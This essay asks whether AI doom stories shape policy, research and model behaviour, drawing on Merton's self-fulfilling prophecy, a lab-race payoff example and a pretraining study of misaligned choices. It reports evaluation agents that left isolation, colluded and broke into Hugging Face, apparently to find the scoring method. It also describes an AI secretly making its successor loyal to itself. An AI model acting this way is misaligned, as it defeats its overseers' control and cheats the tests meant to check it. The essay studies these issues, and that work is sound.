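Joe Biden's case is the easiest to settle, because the source of the anecdote also contains evidence against it. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film to relax at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. The film's villain, a rogue AI called the Entity, sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that, even if Biden had not worried about AI before, he saw "plenty more to worry about" in the film.

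Reed's remark implies that Biden was already concerned. His science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more, and in June, a month before the film opened, he had told campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed to brief him. Demonstrations of working AI products had a clearer effect on the order than the film did. Boak and O'Brien trace one part of the order to fake images of Biden and his dog that aides had shown him. He had also heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The risk of false images led him to make the labelling of AI-generated material a priority.

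J. D. Vance's case involves a different kind of doom story, a forecast written for policymakers. "AI 2027", which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research, with human extinction as one of two endings. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo the following month in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), and his opening questions included when Skynet would be fully operational. Later in May, Douthat interviewed Vance, who said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Vance did not give the title, but he almost certainly meant "AI 2027".

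Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, in a case short of "the ultimate Skynet scenario". Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. In *AI #117*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered this a much better answer than expected, because Vance had taken the question seriously.

It is unclear whether Vance took it seriously because of the scenario, since the interview gives no sign of what he thought before he read it. He worried about teenagers growing attached to chatbots and about the collapse of cybersecurity, but he was relaxed about jobs, citing bank tellers, whose jobs had survived the cash machine. He would probably have been less relaxed if he had fully accepted "AI 2027". His unease also did not lead to regulation. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that in September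 2026 he was still uneasy about some uses of AI, while the administration was still arguing for deregulation and more data centres.

### Who brings up the Terminator

People who want new rules are often accused of exploiting films. In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Charli Carpenter (2016) examined that charge for autonomous weapons. Scholars had often asserted a link between popular culture and global policy but had rarely looked for evidence of it, so Carpenter drew on interviews with leading campaigners and observation at events of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

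Carpenter had already described some of what she saw in 2014, in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority). In May of that year, delegates from 87 countries met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. The campaigners talked about the laws of war and "meaningful human control", and none of them mentioned the Terminator or RoboCop in the formal debate. The speakers who did refer to science fiction were defending the weapons, and they used it to portray the campaign as hype. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons.

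The image had delayed the start of the campaign. Roboticists and philosophers had asked disarmament groups for help years earlier, and the groups refused, partly because they expected people to dismiss the subject as science fiction. They did not launch a campaign until 2013, six years after scientists first raised the alarm. They called the weapons "killer robots" themselves because they thought it better to address the films openly and move on. Carpenter's wording experiment found that the name made almost no difference to public opinion. If her account is right, the Terminator delayed an attempt to regulate a real technology, whereas the Royal Society team had worried mainly that a film would lead to too many rules.

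Carpenter's account is sympathetic to the campaigners and makes them sound a little more restrained than they were. The bibliography of her 2016 study lists two 2014 pieces by Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign: "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", on the campaign's website, and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", for Human Rights Watch. So campaigners used films to reach the public, but left them out when they spoke to diplomats, who could have used film references as a reason to stop listening.

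### The stories governments tell

Stories without robots are easier to find in policy documents than stories with them. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, and themselves as the leaders who would guide their country through it. International competition was part of the story in all four strategies.

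The same story runs through the cases above. Members of the European Parliament wrote that humankind stood on the threshold of a new industrial revolution, and that Europe must not have to live with standards set elsewhere. Vance cited China as his reason for doubting that America could pause. These examples support the Cambridge project's broad claim, which always included non-fictional stories, better than any of the film anecdotes do. They also shift attention from films to ministries and company press offices, where officials and executives have an interest in making AI sound unstoppable. However, a government's strategy does not prove that the story came first, since officials may choose a policy for other reasons and write the story afterwards.

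### Fears that turn out to be true

Some workshop participants thought fear had been good for nuclear safety. From this, the Royal Society team drew the lesson for AI that stories of extreme fear can lead researchers and regulators to consider safety early.

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who spoke at the project's third workshop, has argued that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves attention. On this view, an unlikely disaster can justify a policy, because a 1% chance of losing everything can matter more than a near-certain minor harm. A regulator who waits until disaster looks probable may act too late. But storytellers can invent any number of disasters, and a regulator cannot use this reasoning alone to distinguish those with a 1% chance from those with practically none. Someone still has to estimate the odds and the downsides of the precaution.

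In 2018 the Royal Society team estimated that human-like AI might be decades or centuries away. Eight years later, that looks much too long. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the Associated Press reported that some people called it "Skynet Day".

The nickname is partly fair. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Machines cooperating against their makers' limits is a familiar plot in AI films. But the agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. They had no army and no hostility towards humanity, so the film image of a metal skeleton with a gun would have been a poor guide to what happened.

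The team treated "implausible AI and humanoid robotics" as a single distraction. The violent humanoid is still a bad picture of the danger, but software that escapes its operators' control has become a practical problem for regulators and courts. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In 2018, a law requiring safeguards against that kind of attack could easily have seemed to fit the team's own example of bad regulation, because it would have spent time on a problem that seemed unlikely ever to need it.

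## Can stories about dangerous AI help to bring it about?

They might. Language models learn from text, including text about AI, and the best evidence so far comes from experiments showing that descriptions of badly behaved AI can make small models' choices worse. There is much less evidence that people build dangerous AI because of a story, though talk of an international race could plausibly lead them to do so.

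### The run on the bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) asked readers to imagine a sound bank in 1932. A false rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and by the end of the next day the bank has failed, which makes the rumour true.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. The belief has to be false at first, because a rumour that an already insolvent bank will fail only speeds up the failure rather than causing it. Afterwards, the person who made the prophecy cites the outcome as proof that they were right from the start.

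This implies a test for AI stories, which is whether telling the story made the outcome more likely. A forecast of an AI disaster does not pass just by coming true, since the forecaster may simply have been right. Better evidence would show that the outcome changes when the supposed cause is removed, as in one of Merton's real examples. White trade unionists in the US kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers, which left many of those workers with little work except strikebreaking. In industries where unions later admitted them, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared.

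Merton also described the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", now usually called a self-defeating prophecy, which changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. Most people who warn about AI hope their warnings will have this effect. Some participants in the Cambridge workshops thought fear of nuclear accidents had worked this way. Successful warnings are hard to recognise, because if engineers fix a fault in response, the disaster never happens and the person who gave the warning looks like an alarmist. One story can also have both effects, if one company reads it and adds safeguards while another decides that anything so powerful must be worth getting first.

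### What AI researchers read

The Royal Society team claimed in 2018 that stories influence AI research. For *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard looked for evidence of this by interviewing 20 practising AI researchers in the UK about what they read for pleasure and combining the answers with earlier accounts. Literature played some part in what the researchers studied, why they entered the field, how they bonded with colleagues and how they explained their work. It also came up when they thought about ethics and the kind of society their research might lead to.

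*Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022) gives mostly mild examples of fiction influencing AI researchers. One team read William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* when it came out and started thinking about a cooler interface, though their research ideas came from elsewhere. Another researcher went into cognitive robotics largely because of Asimov's robot stories. A major AI centre has named communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, which one researcher took as a sign that she ought to read them.

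People very rarely build something straight out of a story, according to Dillon. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a novel, though it is often cited as an example. In a truer example, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky spent six months with scientists at a US national laboratory trying, without success, to design a pulley for the space elevator in Clarke's fiction.

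None of this evidence comes close to passing Merton's test. People can't easily say what they would have built without the books they liked, and someone who is already keen on robots is more likely to pick up Asimov. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call the work a pilot study and want others to test their categories. The examples also don't suggest that fiction makes AI more dangerous. Interviewees mentioned *The Terminator* partly because they have to deal with it when they talk to the public, and an engineer who has read about a disaster may well take more care. If fiction affects safety, it probably does so slowly, by influencing who joins the field and what they talk about, and 20 interviews could not detect that.

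### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the story that one country must beat another to advanced AI as a separate risk from an actual race. They worried that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict might become more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. They also accepted that talk of a race reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

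Talk of an AI race could start one by changing what the rival expects. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, a 2024 essay, points out that when American executives warn Washington about China, Chinese leaders hear the warning too. If they come to believe falling behind would do permanent damage, they have a reason to hurry. Merton gave a similar example of two nations that believe war is inevitable. Each arms itself against the other's "defensive" preparations until war comes.

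An example with invented numbers shows when such a story makes a difference. Two labs each choose care or haste without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one lab's payoff.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 3 | 0 |
| Haste | 2 | 1 |

Suppose each lab thinks its rival will be hasty with probability *p*. On average, care is worth 3(1 − *p*) and haste is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p* = 2 − *p*, so care is better only if *p* is below one half. At 0.3, care is worth 2.1 and haste 1.7, so both labs are careful and get 3 each. If a story then spreads that the other lab is reckless, and each lab's estimate rises to 0.6, care is worth 1.2 and haste 1.4, so both labs hurry and get 1 each. Both were careful before the story spread, but each can now cite the other's haste as proof that the story was true.

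The story has no effect if haste against a careful rival is worth 4 instead of 2. The expected value of haste is then 4 − 3*p* and that of care is 3 − 3*p*, so a lab gains 1 by hurrying, whatever it believes about its rival. Both labs would race even without the story.

Much of the argument about race talk therefore depends on the payoffs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is closer to the version in which trust matters, because winning is worth less than it looks. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, its rivals would have grounds to attack the project before it was finished. They also argue that only an extremely fast jump in ability would give such an advantage, and that developers are most likely to lose control during such a jump. In *Against racing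 to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that a country might be right to race if its opponent were certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence what its opponent does.

Stories can also change how people see the payoffs. The investor Marc Andreessen has written that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance. Anyone who believes this will put a very high value on winning, and may end up in the version of the game where rushing is always the best strategy.

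### Has race talk started a race?

The story of an AI race with China has spread in the US. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces it to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned officials in American intelligence about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his own organisation could not keep up without billions of dollars of public money. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch. Companies have since used China as an argument against a Californian bill on safety testing and for more Pentagon spending on AI.

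Evidence from China is much weaker. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see no clear sign that China is trying to beat the US to superintelligence, and Transformer reports that the country's most comprehensive AI strategy mentions neither superintelligence nor AGI. If China isn't racing, the race story rests on a false belief, as Merton's definition requires, but nine years of American talk haven't yet made it come true. Rendall and colleagues say only that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. The closest thing to direct evidence is an anecdote from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

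American officials have also used the same story to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration used it to defend keeping advanced chips from China, and the Trump administration has used it to defend deregulation and wider exports of American technology, including some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. As with the national AI strategies, the policies may have come before the story.

Doom stories could contribute to the danger when people treat it as a reason to hurry. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the US should stay well ahead in AI, partly so that it could use some of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that the US government would care enough about safety to use the lead that way.

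Fear of dangerous AI has also given the field another leading developer. Researchers who were alarmed at how fast OpenAI was moving quit and founded Anthropic, which now competes with it. Whether this made a disaster more likely depends on how much Anthropic's safety research has achieved and how far its competition has sped up other developers. Nobody can observe how the past few years would have gone without the company.

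### Models that learn from text about AI

Merton thought that self-fulfilling prophecies occur only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Language models complicate this claim because they are machines whose behaviour depends on what people have written, including a great deal about machines.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word in a large amount of text, much of it from the web. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, using example conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers. A model is misaligned if it acts against what its developers intend, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. In 2025, the researcher Alex Turner wrote about "self-fulfilling misalignment", the worry that a model learns from pretraining how AIs are supposed to behave and then behaves that way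 when addressed as an AI.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining models from scratch on text that differed in its coverage of AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which is small by commercial standards. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out about 9% of the pretraining text to remove discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. Others were trained on the ordinary text plus a small amount of invented material about AIs in risky situations. The AI behaved badly in some of these documents and well in others.

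The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The scenario comes from "AI 2027", the forecast that Vance apparently read. The main test covered the same situations as the invented documents. The researchers also held out a set of questions for which they had written no documents, to see whether any effect carried over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

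| What the model read about AI | Main test | Held-out questions | Main test after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Ordinary text with AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples in the last 9% of pretraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Bad examples in the final 1% only | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

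The filtered model is the best evidence that existing writing about AI does some harm. With that writing filtered out, misaligned choices fell by 14 points on the main test and by 18 on the held-out questions. This is close to the comparison Merton's test requires, between outcomes with and without the story. But the filter also removed cheerful articles about AI, so the fall may not be due to doom stories alone.

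Extra bad examples had a less consistent effect. When the researchers spread them throughout pretraining, the main score rose from 45% to 51% and the held-out score did not change. A model that answered at random would score about 50%, so the rise could just mean that the model's answers had become more random. After post-training, this model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove.

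Bad examples added late in pretraining, by contrast, raised the scores well above chance, including on the held-out questions, and post-training did not bring them back down to the baseline. Real doom stories are scattered across the web, so their effect is probably closer to that of the examples added throughout pretraining. A developer who happened to fill the last stage of pretraining with accounts of scheming AI would have more reason to worry.

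### Films, essays and real incidents

The study's invented documents included science fiction passages and plot summaries, but also research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters, so the study does not isolate the effect of films.

A side experiment suggests that fiction may be the weaker influence. The researchers gave some models long stories about admirable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The stories improved the models' choices far less than the shorter, denser documents did. Tice and colleagues think this may be because stories spend so many words on plot and scenery, or because these particular stories rarely involved high-stakes choices like those in the test. They did not test stories about hostile robots. If the same pattern holds for those, essays by people who worry about AI would affect a model more than *The Terminator*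 does, since the essays explain plainly how a deceptive AI might reason.

These results may not apply to the models people use in late 2026. The researchers trained each version only once, because a single run took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, so they could not measure how much the scores vary by chance. Picking one of two written answers is also very different from carrying out a plan. Commercial developers also use much more elaborate post-training. OLMo-2 7B, a public model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained without the invented documents and scored 8% on the main test under the same instruction. It differs from the experimental models in many ways, but its score suggests that a model can do well on this test without such documents.

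The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face resembled a film plot, but that doesn't show that the OpenAI agents learned the behavior from films. Showing that would require training similar agents without text about rogue AI and finding that they broke in less often. The agents seem to have been after the scoring method, so training that rewards high scores is at least as likely a cause.

The experiment gives people who write about dangerous AI little reason to stop, even though models now train on their work. Good examples cut misaligned choices to 9% while all the ordinary writing about AI stayed in the training data, though scores on general tests of ability fell by two to four points on average. Filtering out that writing as well only lowered the figure for misaligned choices to 4%. Many of the good examples also describe the danger in some detail, with the AI considering the harmful action,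 explaining why it might be tempting, and then deciding against it.
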